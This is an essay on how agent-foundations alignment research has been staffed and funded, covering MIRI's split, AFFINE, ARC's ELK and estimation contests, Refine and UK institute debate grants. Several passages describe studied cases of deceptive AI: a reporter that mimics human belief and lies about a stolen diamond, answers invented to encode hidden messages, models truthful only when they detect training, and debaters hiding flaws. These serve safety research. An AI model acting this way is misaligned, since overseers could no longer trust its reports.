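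Demski gave a departing researcher's account of the split in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Discussions about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same work, and he planned to keep working on the tiling agents problem. In his view, the main obstacle is that an agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail.

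He was also tired of secrecy. MIRI's researchers had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but he never understood what. He thought private research was significantly slower because it lacked useful feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He began holding some of his research calls in public.

Demski invited readers to support him through small monthly donations. One replied that he would need hundreds of supporters, all giving at the highest level he offered, to earn a salary. Another told him to add a level of $10,000 a month, which would pay for a full-time alignment researcher. He soon found one person willing to give $500 a month, but raising money this way takes time that a salaried researcher can spend on mathematics.

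### AFFINE, from shared home to seminar

Supporters of the team thought a new organization would let the researchers choose their own agendas and raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's political views. But the former members had not settled on a leader or a common research program, and some of their supporters thought they shouldn't force one. The supporters therefore favored an umbrella organization for individual researchers, which might later become a team.

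They set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a 2025 grant to AFFINE of $79,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. At $10,000 a month, this would have paid one researcher for about eight months. AFFINE did not become the shared employer its founders had wanted, and the researchers mostly went on applying for money separately.

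AFFINE then turned to training, holding a seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside, with free accommodation and meals. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part remotely. Thirty people attended in person. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors, and Demski gave a remote talk on the ways a measure can stop being useful once someone optimizes for it.

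The organizers wanted participants to think about the whole alignment problem without worrying about results. But according to their retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), participants suspected they would be judged on output and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organizers called a mandatory meeting to tell everyone to stop concentrating on presentable work. They found it helped to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theory, not experiments or anything a person could finish in a month.

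AFFINE had too few good mentors for its participants, as Soares's team had. It built an app in which participants could offer to explain a topic to others, and participants did most of the teaching. This allows a larger group to learn from a few experts, but participants may teach each other things that are wrong. The organizers concluded that they should schedule fewer activities and leave more time for conversations at whiteboards.

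A month later, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from it. Such ratings predict little about research, since first-time participants in MIRI's 2013 workshops were nearly as happy and most of them did little independent work afterward. Some AFFINE participants did not want to become researchers and came because they worked on policy or public communication.

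According to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, a second seminar will take place in January 2027. The core team of three asked for two months' pay at minimum wage to prepare it. They also want to start a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that supports several research organizations.

### Condensation

The most substantial theory from the team's members since the split is Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a 2025 paper about how a mind should divide its knowledge into concepts. Demski explained it for a wider audience in a piece also titled *Condensation* (Demski, 2025). Ordinary information theory is about storing data in as little space as possible, but a reader may then have to unpack all of it to answer a single question. Eisenstat's theory is about organizing data so that a reader can answer questions while retrieving as little of it as possible.

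Demski compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps with, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take up 20 pages and also require the same 10 pages on differential equations. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk fetches 50 pages for every visitor. If each subject has its own notebook, with the equations copied into both, the clerk fetches 30 pages for a visitor who asks about one subject and 60 for a visitor who asks about both. If the equations are in a third notebook instead, the clerk still fetches 30 pages for one subject but only 50 for both. The third notebook represents a concept that the two subjects share.

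Eisenstat proved that people who organize the same information nearly as well as possible, in this sense, will have approximately matching concepts. They could therefore translate between their systems of ideas. This matters for alignment because people who want to give an AI a goal need some assurance that its concepts correspond to theirs. So far the result depends on idealized conditions. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), he works through an artificial example with biased dice and writes that less artificial ones would be helpful. He also considers one of his central definitions long and partly arbitrary.

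Eisenstat invited anyone making a serious effort on these problems to contact him. He described the parts of his research program as mostly independent once a reader knows the basic definitions, so several people can now work at the same time on a framework that one person had to create. Others have already begun, and he cites four posts by Demski, Jeremy Gillen and two other writers. He also credits Kaarel Hänni and James Cook with some of the ideas behind the program. Gillen had been on Soares's junior team, and Hänni was a mentor at AFFINE's seminar. Demski and Eisenstat kept exchanging ideas after the split, and Demski's second post, *Condensation and Relevance*, came out of their conversations.

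Eisenstat may never have left MIRI, however. MIRI's staff page, *Team*, still listed him and Fallenstein as researchers in May 2026, but not Garrabrant, Demski or Benson-Tilsen. If the page is correct, MIRI closed the team but kept some of its members, and the main result since the closure came from someone MIRI was still paying.

### How many people do this work now

Nobody publishes a regular count of agent foundations researchers. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It lists as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a new organization called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. One reader replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on current models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates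 that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on incrementally improving the behavior of existing models.

The groups closest to MIRI's old team are very small. Alex Altair, whose essay on the field appears at the start of this account, runs Dovetail. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, he said it averaged about two full-time people that year. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people, including Eisenstat and John Wentworth, study why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, initially planned to specify an AI's goal mathematically and to hire more theorists if it could afford them. Two of its people now help run AFFINE.

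Together, these groups, MIRI's former and remaining theorists, Kosoy and Appel, and the few people at Google DeepMind number roughly 15 to 30 people. Academics and independent researchers may bring the total to between 20 and 50, but the upper figure is mostly a guess. The field is several times larger than MIRI's team was, but its members are spread across many small groups.

Sequent, since renamed Resolution, plans to be much larger. Clark (2026) reported in June, in *Import AI 461*, that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, had founded it together. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient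 Giving*). The grant is about 2,000 times AFFINE's $79,000, but agent foundations is one of many topics that interest Resolution, and it may not hire anyone to lead that work.

Resolution's founders argue for a large organization. They expect progress in one area to fill gaps in another, which is easier if the researchers work in the same building. If separate organizations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six exchanges. Teams in a large organization can also share the cost of security and engineers, which the founders need because they intend to automate much of the research. To keep the advantages of small teams, they plan to give each research director wide freedom over hiring and direction.

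That structure might avoid some of the coordination problems of MIRI's 2017 program, but it is too early to tell. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that they may make experienced researchers scarcer elsewhere. AFFINE trains newcomers but has almost no money to employ them, so someone who did well at its seminar could still struggle to find a job in agent foundations.

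### Output before and after the closure

From January 2018 to June 2024, the team's own members published three major frameworks: *Embedded Agency*, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. In the two years and five months since, Eisenstat's *Condensation* is the only comparable one. At the earlier pace of a little under one every two years, the team would have produced about 1.1 in the later period. If such results arrive at random, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of producing none. These numbers are too small to show whether the closure halved the team's productivity or had no effect.

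The comparison also depends on what is counted. Garrabrant's 2022 posts on geometric rationality, about agents that maximize a geometric rather than an ordinary average, could count as a fourth framework from before the closure. Some of the work behind *Condensation* may also predate the closure, since such a theory can take years to develop. Garrabrant contributed to every earlier framework, so a change in his work alone could make the whole team look more or less productive. Public information about what he has done since 2024 is sparse.

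Comparing individuals gives slightly better evidence of what an institution adds. Eisenstat apparently kept his position and published a new theory. Demski lost his, spent months on the decision and the search for money, and has since mainly published explanations of Eisenstat's work while teaching newcomers. But he had also written many explanations at MIRI, and after leaving he was free to discuss his research publicly. By 2026 he was reporting that a new AI model helped him keep making progress. The clearest loss was research time. MIRI had paid several people to think for years without having to produce anything on a schedule, and AFFINE could not raise enough to do the same for even one of them.

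## Contests, an incubator and grants that opened theory to more people

Newcomers who cannot find a job in agent foundations can still contribute to theory from outside, and three organizations besides MIRI have paid newcomers to try. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group that Paul Christiano founded in Berkeley, held a contest in early 2022. That summer Conjecture, the startup that had published its secrecy rules, opened an incubator called Refine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research grant program in 2025. The three organizations differed most in how much of the problem they had worked out before newcomers arrived.

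### A diamond and a camera

ARC's contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem using the example of a building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves.

The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI does it. The AI includes a predictor that has learned to forecast what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch some of the forecast videos and mark the ones that look good, and the AI then searches for actions whose forecasts they would approve of. Nobody can follow all of these actions. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, and the forecast video would look perfect.

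The predictor must somehow have taken the screen into account to forecast that video. ARC's starting point was to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter has to learn from those answers and then answer honestly in harder situations.

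At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. A direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator would search those points for the diamond and answer "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator computes what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever that person would be right. Once the screen goes up, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is still there. Nothing in the training data favors the translator, and the simulator may be easier to learn, since a person's model of the world can be much simpler than a powerful AI's.

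ARC looks for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where the method would produce the simulator. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible. The builder then tries to fix the method, and the two repeat the process. This provides feedback that conceptual researchers often lack, because ARC can reject an idea with one clear counterexample, without building anything.

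### 197 proposals

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), invited anyone to play the builder by submitting proposals until mid-February 2022. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed. A proposal that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or if ARC needed a new idea to break it. ARC thought many people might be able to help because it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training methods.

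Entrants had to understand ARC's report, but they didn't need years of preparation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, spent 20 to 30 hours and came up with proposals worth $15,000 in prize money, which he could not collect because he was on ARC's board. He didn't consider them real progress on alignment, but he thought he had achieved his aim of understanding the report well enough to find flaws in it.

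The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. If the hours Karnofsky spent were typical, ARC got about two and a half years of full-time work in a couple of months, at roughly $55 an hour.

Several submissions contained tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its results list 29 credits under six prize-winning strategies, with 16 of those credits under a single strategy.

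In that strategy, another AI tries to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. A human simulator should do badly, because its answers depend only on what a person could see. But a reporter could hide extra information in its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC's next counterexample used questions that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. If nobody can check the answers, the reporter can make them up to encode a message.

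Sam Marks alone received credit for a quite different idea, that training could penalize sudden changes in a model's answers between nearly identical situations. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The last two thefts are almost identical, so a translator's answers hardly change, but a simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC objected that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes little inside the machine, but the new sentence can describe a completely different world, so the translator would be penalized too.

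The convergence is a good example of attempts that are not independent, since entrants had all read the same report and had to get past the same list of counterexamples. Some were already well established in the field, such as Abram Demski, then at MIRI, and James Payor, whom MIRI hired as an engineer in 2018. Another 197 proposals under the same rules would probably have added much less than the first 197.

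ARC also held the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it offered to answer any question, however "dumb". One entrant, who had just moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later said that most of the value came from seeing ARC's game of proposals and counterexamples. Judging took a lot of work because ARC had to read every proposal and look for a way to break it. ARC acknowledged that its standards had shifted between the first and second halves of the contest.

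The contest did not lead to a large staff at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had five full-time researchers in September 2026. Only one of them, Jacob Hilton, appears in the contest results. Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, had suggested penalizing reporters that depend on too many parts of the predictor. The contest may have had little to do with his joining, and ARC may have hired other entrants who have since left.

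### ARC's later contest, with a score

Since the 2022 contest, ARC's research has moved on to explaining a neural network's behavior by analyzing its internal numbers instead of watching it run. Someone who knew why a model's answers were right during training could predict when they would stop being right. For example, a model might give true answers only when it detects signs that it is being trained.

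ARC is building up to this from networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The task is to calculate a network's average output over random inputs. Each artificial neuron in the first layer forms a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs *z*, or zero if *z* is negative. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, *z* follows a bell curve centered on zero, and its standard deviation σ depends only on the weights. The neuron's average output is then

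E[max(*z*, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ,

and nobody has to run the network to find it. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. Sampling needs about a hundred times as many runs to make the typical error ten times smaller. In deeper layers, however, the inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped. The calculation then needs approximations, and their errors can build up from layer to layer.

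In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published methods that beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper. The result is clear, but the problem is far simpler than the one a trained AI poses. A researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote on its blog that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since then. This is one insider's impression, but outsiders can check the methods behind it.

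They can also try to improve on them. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened this problem to the public in May 2026 and called ARC's earlier prizes "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". Contestants submit a program that receives a network's weights and has to estimate its average output with a limited amount of computation. According to AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, the score for each network is

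score = (mean squared error) × max(0.5, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation the program used and *B* is the most it may use. Lower scores are better, and a program that stays under its budget gets a bonus of up to one half. During the first phase, a team could submit 50 programs a day. In 2022, ARC's staff had to think about each proposal themselves.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best programs in the first phase mostly used variations of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best programs to avoid sampling altogether. For the second phase, which closed to submissions in October 2026, ARC made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give the kind of method it wanted a better chance. Prizes totaled $50,000 in the first phase and $100,000 in the second.

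A contestant can therefore do well without helping ARC understand anything. ARC made this more likely by encouraging contestants to use AI models, which can keep adjusting a program until the score improves. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $30,000 over the two phases for the methods that most improve understanding. ARC said it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by AI. It would choose the winners at its own discretion, so the part of the contest closest to its research still depended on its judgment.

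ARC also plans to hire. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announced that Christiano, who had left to work on AI policy in government, was executive director again and that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the following months. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He also wants to hire someone to automate as much of ARC's own work as possible, so some of the growth may come from automation rather than added staff.

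Most newcomers to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) start with a visit of one to three months. According to *Researcher (expression of interest)*, ARC expects to offer full-time jobs to between a third and a half of its visitors, and to hire people without a visit only if they have a clear research record. ARC thus relies on a long trial to judge people, as MIRI came to do after its early workshops, even though ARC can now score strangers' programs automatically.

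### Refine

Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, expected its participants to develop their own research agendas, and he wanted these to be as distinct as Christiano's or Vanessa Kosoy's. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that no existing approach was likely to solve alignment and that the field needed many more people trying different ones. Most training programs relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions along with their knowledge.

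Five people took part in the program from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, paid for the program, including the participants' travel, housing and stipends. None of them was British or American. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

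Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on different ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed each idea's assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi. They continued with an idea if it seemed worth extending, and otherwise wrote up what they had learned and started on another. Shimi worked as a generalist mentor so that participants wouldn't inherit one researcher's outlook. This also saved time for the few people with established agendas. Five of those people, including Kosoy, John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, agreed to evaluate at least some of the work at the end.

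A few weeks after the program finished, Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that it scored zero out of five on its original target. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but not radically new ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. The participants had published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All five said they would highly recommend the program.

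Shimi thought he had not pursued the target hard enough. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Independent researchers also need to generate their own ideas, change their minds when they are wrong, and cope with uncertain income and little encouragement. Most participants were good at these things, but each had at least one weakness. The program spent too long on Shimi's ideas and on feedback. He would have preferred to start with a broad survey of the field and exercises in criticizing existing views, because mentors then spend less effort connecting a participant's idea to the actual problem.

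This verdict was probably too harsh for a three-month program. If each of the five participants had a 5 percent chance of finding a radically new direction, there would be a 77 percent chance that none of them did. A person familiar with the program also thought Shimi's standard was severe, because even a perfectly run program would mostly produce variations on existing approaches. Some of the results came later, when Leake founded the nonprofit Orthogonal and Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded the research group Timaeus. Refine may deserve only part of the credit, since its participants had been thinking about alignment before they joined.

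Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to invent new directions, because it left them to answer the hardest question later: what would actually solve alignment. He thought this approach made sense for someone who had no plan of their own or expected advanced AI to be decades away. But he had a plan, and he thought most other people who ran training programs were better at it than he was. He decided against another cohort and went back to research, an example of how a program that depends on an unusual mentor can end when that mentor has better work to do.

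### The UK institute's subproblems and grants

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute takes almost the opposite approach. Its May 2025 research agenda starts from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The team sketches such an argument for a future AI, looks for the steps nobody can yet justify, and tries to state each one as a problem that a specialist can work on. A complexity theorist or game theorist can then contribute without first developing a view on the whole of alignment.

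Its main early example was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges the argument. For the safety case, developers need evidence that the AI has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the AI will stay honest once in use, and that occasional errors will not be disastrous. The second requirement has a well-known weakness. A dishonest AI can break a false claim into a hundred smaller ones, one of which is wrong, and its opponent and the judge may both be unable to find the mistake.

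In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, published a form of debate that partly solves this. One AI breaks up the claim, and the second gives each piece a probability of being true without having to find the flaw. If the second AI gives each of a hundred independent pieces a 99 percent chance, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent, so the original claim looks doubtful. The first AI then has to pick an estimate it thinks is wrong and argue about that piece. The proof assumes that an honest argument's conclusion does not depend on very small errors in the probabilities. Another mathematician can study which real questions meet that condition without redoing the proof.

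The institute pays for outside work through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The fund offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, with new backers including OpenAI, and the institute had announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries. The fund covers experiments as well as theory, so only some of these projects are conceptual research. Most have also had less than a year, which is a short time to prove new theorems, and especially to find out whether they matter.

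### What newcomers had to bring

| Attempt | What the organizers had already settled | What newcomers had to supply | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | The broad goal of solving alignment | A new research direction | 5 people for 3 months |
| ARC's 2022 contest | The problem and a list of counterexamples | A method that survived the list | 197 proposals, $274,000 |
| ARC's 2026 contest | The problem and an automatic score | A program with a low score | $150,000 in prizes |
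| Alignment Project | Research areas and many stated subproblems | A solution, or progress toward one | First 60 projects, from a £27 million fund |

Refine's participants needed the most research taste, because they had to decide what was worth working on. ARC's entrants could use its list of counterexamples to reject many bad ideas, and a contestant in 2026 did not need to understand alignment at all. More people can therefore take part when the organizers do more of the conceptual work. Garrabrant's group in Los Angeles had a similar advantage once he defined the Benford test.

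That preparation is slow. ARC published the diamond example in December 2021 and took almost four and a half years to reach a problem it could score automatically. Its agenda changed in that time, so a large contest on an early version might have had hundreds of people working on something ARC later set aside. Refine avoided that risk by leaving the choice of direction open, but its participants had to do the preparation themselves in ten weeks.

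Giving outsiders stated subproblems also narrows what they are likely to find. A complexity theorist with a grant to study debate can improve the proof or show that one of its assumptions fails, but has little reason to ask whether debate is the right approach. The institute's own team has to ask that and fit the solutions back into a safety case. Muehlhauser had seen mathematicians work on problems very close to MIRI's and produce nothing MIRI could use. Writing each problem as a gap in a specific argument should make such unusable results less common. But checking 60 projects against the argument takes time from people who understand all of it, and by June 2026 some of the institute's researchers had left to help found Resolution.

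## Rival explanations of the record

Most attempts to add people to conceptual research produced little visible progress, and the people involved disagree about why. Conceptual steps may have to come in a fixed order. Good judgment may be rare and slow to teach. Secrecy may have kept researchers from using each other's work. They may have chosen problems that were too hard or irrelevant. Too few people may have tried for too short a time. The explanations lead to different predictions about who succeeds, how results build on each other and what another hire would add.

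### Steps that have to come in order

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) expected that naming the alignment problem precisely would be a serial challenge, because people can clear up some confusions only after others. He also thought history showed that such advances regularly come from small communities and spread quickly once the concepts are coherent. If he was right, a field loses little by having few people work on a concept, because others can pick it up soon after it is finished.

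If the order of steps is what matters, completing one should put the next within reach of many people, and several of them should take it at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Agent foundations has one modest example. Garrabrant's 2013 proposal for logical uncertainty turned out to be, at best, equivalent to one Demski had published the year before. Nobody is known to have duplicated Garrabrant's later insight about gamblers, but hardly anyone else was looking for it.

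The results also don't form the single chain that this explanation predicts. Soares listed what he saw as MIRI's conceptual contributions up to 2018. Timeless decision theory and its successors do form a chain, but reflective oracles, robust cooperation and the early work on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) did not have to wait for one another. The team's main frameworks after 2018 were also mostly separate.

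A defender of the serial view can answer that these are all early steps, and that the step that depends on them all is still to come. Soares's example of Archimedes shows how hard this is to check. Archimedes had enough intuition to do useful work in integral and differential calculus roughly two thousand years before anyone made it a formal subject. The delay may have occurred because the formal theory needed symbolic algebra first, or because too few people worked on it in between.

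The need to do the steps in order explains why two people could not have split the last ten months of work before Garrabrant's insight, but not why ten people could not each have started a separate sequence of steps.

### Rare taste and slow teaching

To start a chain, someone has to pick a question worth years of work. If only a few people can do that, and others learn it only by working with them, a group can grow no faster than those few can train them. Resolution also holds that researchers acquire this tacit knowledge through long experience and intensive mentorship.

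Suppose training takes three years and each person with good taste trains one newcomer at a time. If every trainee succeeds, four people become 32 in nine years. If one trainee in four succeeds, four become about eight. A shortage of teachers can hold a field back for a decade. It eases if trainees stay and teach in turn, but few of MIRI's did.

The taste explanation correctly predicts that a few people should account for most of the key ideas. Garrabrant's name is on most of MIRI's major theoretical results from 2016 to 2021. The explanation also fits the slow start of Soares's junior team. But MIRI did not train Garrabrant, who had worked on logical uncertainty for over a year before he talked to anyone there, and Demski had published his proposal before his first MIRI workshop. MIRI seems to have found researchers who already had taste rather than taught it to them. If so, a wider search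 would help more than extra mentoring, although MIRI's open call of 2013 suggests that such searches take a lot of resources.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI's theory team, wrote that it isn't feasible to direct people to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. He also thought few people are inclined to keep a large question open for years while still making cumulative progress. He acknowledged that he might be deluded. His comments appeared under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post about mathematicians' reactions to AI.

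The explanation based on taste has a real weakness. Insiders recognize taste partly by whether a person cares about their questions, so they may mistake a talented newcomer who thinks the agenda is wrong for one without taste.

### Secrecy

If secrecy was the main obstacle, progress should have been good before 2017, poor afterward, and better for public work than for private work done at the same time. The last prediction roughly held, since the private engineering program failed while the theory team published several frameworks. But the private program also had a new theory, new kinds of staff and more ambitious aims, which could also explain its failure.

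Secrecy does not explain MIRI's earlier results well. MIRI published nearly everything it produced from 2013 to 2015, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers were still mostly unimpressed. Refine and ARC's first contest also worked in the open and produced no breakthrough. Secrecy probably prevented some useful conversations at MIRI, as it did for Kwa's team, but MIRI's progress was already slow before it stopped publishing openly.

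People who blame secrecy can reply that a paper outsiders can't follow shares almost as little as an unpublished one, and many readers said they couldn't follow MIRI's papers. This is a fair point, though it implies that unclear writing was as much to blame as policy.

### The wrong problems, or impossible ones

Adding researchers doesn't help if the problem is impossible or irrelevant. Open Philanthropy's advisers had both worries about MIRI's work in 2016. Some thought that solving MIRI's problems could be beneficial but that progress would be difficult. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning's progress in the ten years since has made this the hardest of the recorded objections to answer.

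A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* gave two mathematical reasons to expect trouble in agent foundations. First, the field has tried from the start to prove things about programs, and most questions about programs in general are intractable. Mathematicians make progress in such fields by working on cases with enough structure. Second, other problems are ill-defined. An agent that runs a fixed program may need to ask what would happen if the program gave an output that it provably doesn't give, which means reasoning about a mathematical falsehood as if it were true. Before anyone can prove a theorem about the right way to do this, someone has to make a philosophical decision about what properties the right way should have. A working mathematician replied that they had the same impression.

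Logical induction is a counterexample to the claim that all these problems are intractable. The problem had looked at least as vague as the others, and Garrabrant made it precise and solved it. But machine-learning researchers don't use the result, so it doesn't answer the objection that the problems are irrelevant. If they were irrelevant, hiring more researchers would look successful by paper count, because they would produce more theorems, but it would not make AI systems safer.

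Geoffrey Irving, who has since co-founded Resolution, described a different way to find conceptual problems in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. While he was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She quickly found and fixed flaws in the rules until she got stuck on the problem of errors that neither side can find, which Irving and his colleagues partly solved in 2025. Irving said this obstacle is easy to write down as theory, but researchers first found it through experiments. This supports the critics who want agent foundations to have more contact with observation.

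But Irving also wants agent foundations in Resolution's portfolio. He thinks the field's work on systems that reason about themselves could help with training methods in which AI systems supervise each other. The problems may therefore be relevant in a way that neither MIRI nor its reviewers expected, though only later work on such methods could confirm this.

### Too few people for too short a time

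Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment is at most 20 to 25 years old, and that for most of that time people did very little work, and on only a couple of approaches. He thinks even the right definitions of core concepts may be easy to find, because people haven't tried very hard yet.

The amount of work was certainly small. Going by the staff numbers MIRI reported, its researchers spent very roughly 50 person-years on agent foundations from 2013 to mid-2024. Suppose a decisive advance comes at random, on average once every *m* researcher-years. The chance that *t* researcher-years produce none is

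*e*^(−*t*/*m*).

If a decisive advance takes an average of *m* = 20 researcher-years, fifty researcher-years would produce none only 8 percent of the time, so the record is evidence against the problem being that easy. If *m* is 100, the chance of finding none is 61 percent, and it would take about 300 researcher-years, or fifty people working for six years, to bring that down to 5 percent. MIRI's failure to find a decisive advance is therefore weak evidence about whether a field of fifty could find one.

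This assumes that the fifty would try different things. Entrants in ARC's first contest mostly didn't, and the larger workshops of 2013 produced less per person than the first small one. More people would probably have helped, but by less than the formula implies.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the shortage is much worse. By his rough estimate, three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. He would put more effort into making people more intelligent. Anyone who wants to keep hiring should say in advance how many researcher-years without success would change their mind, because otherwise they could blame any failure on having too few people.

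### Explanations the cases cannot separate

| Explanations | What both predict | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, or too few people | Long gaps between results | Giving several groups the same starting point and seeing whether they reach the next step together |
| Rare taste, or the wrong problems | Able newcomers produce little of value | Written forecasts by insiders of which ideas outsiders will later use |
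| Secrecy, or a mistaken theory | The 2017 program fails | Publishing its technical records and seeing how fast outsiders find a flaw |
| Fixed order, or an impossible problem | Everyone is stuck at the same step | Someone getting past it, or proving that nobody can |

MIRI could still run the secrecy test if it decided the old records were safe to release. The other tests need more groups than the field has had. Research on science as a whole has far more cases but measures progress much more crudely.

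### Small teams and large fields

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether a work replaced the ideas before it or built on them. If later authors cite a paper without citing its references, it has probably replaced them. The disruption score is

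*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *b* the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. A paper with *a* = 8, *b* = 2 and *c* = 10 scores 0.3.

As teams grew from one to 50 members, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, patents by 30 and software by 50. Most of the effect remained when Wu and his colleagues compared the same people's work on small and large teams, so original people's preference for working alone does not fully explain it.

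Other researchers dispute the measure. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores fall simply because reference lists have grown longer. In their reanalysis, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and it turned positive at eight or more authors. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, found that a paper automatically gets the highest score if the database has lost its references, because *b* and *c* are then zero. They mainly dispute a reported decline in disruption over time, but their criticism applies to the same formula.

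The original finding, even if it holds, is about the number of authors on a paper. An institute with 20 theorists who write in pairs would count as ten small teams. The finding therefore supports keeping projects small but gives little reason to limit the number of researchers in a field.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines whole fields, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In larger fields, new ideas rarely displaced the most-cited papers. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 percent received 1.5 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 0.1 percent received 5.7 percent. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones.

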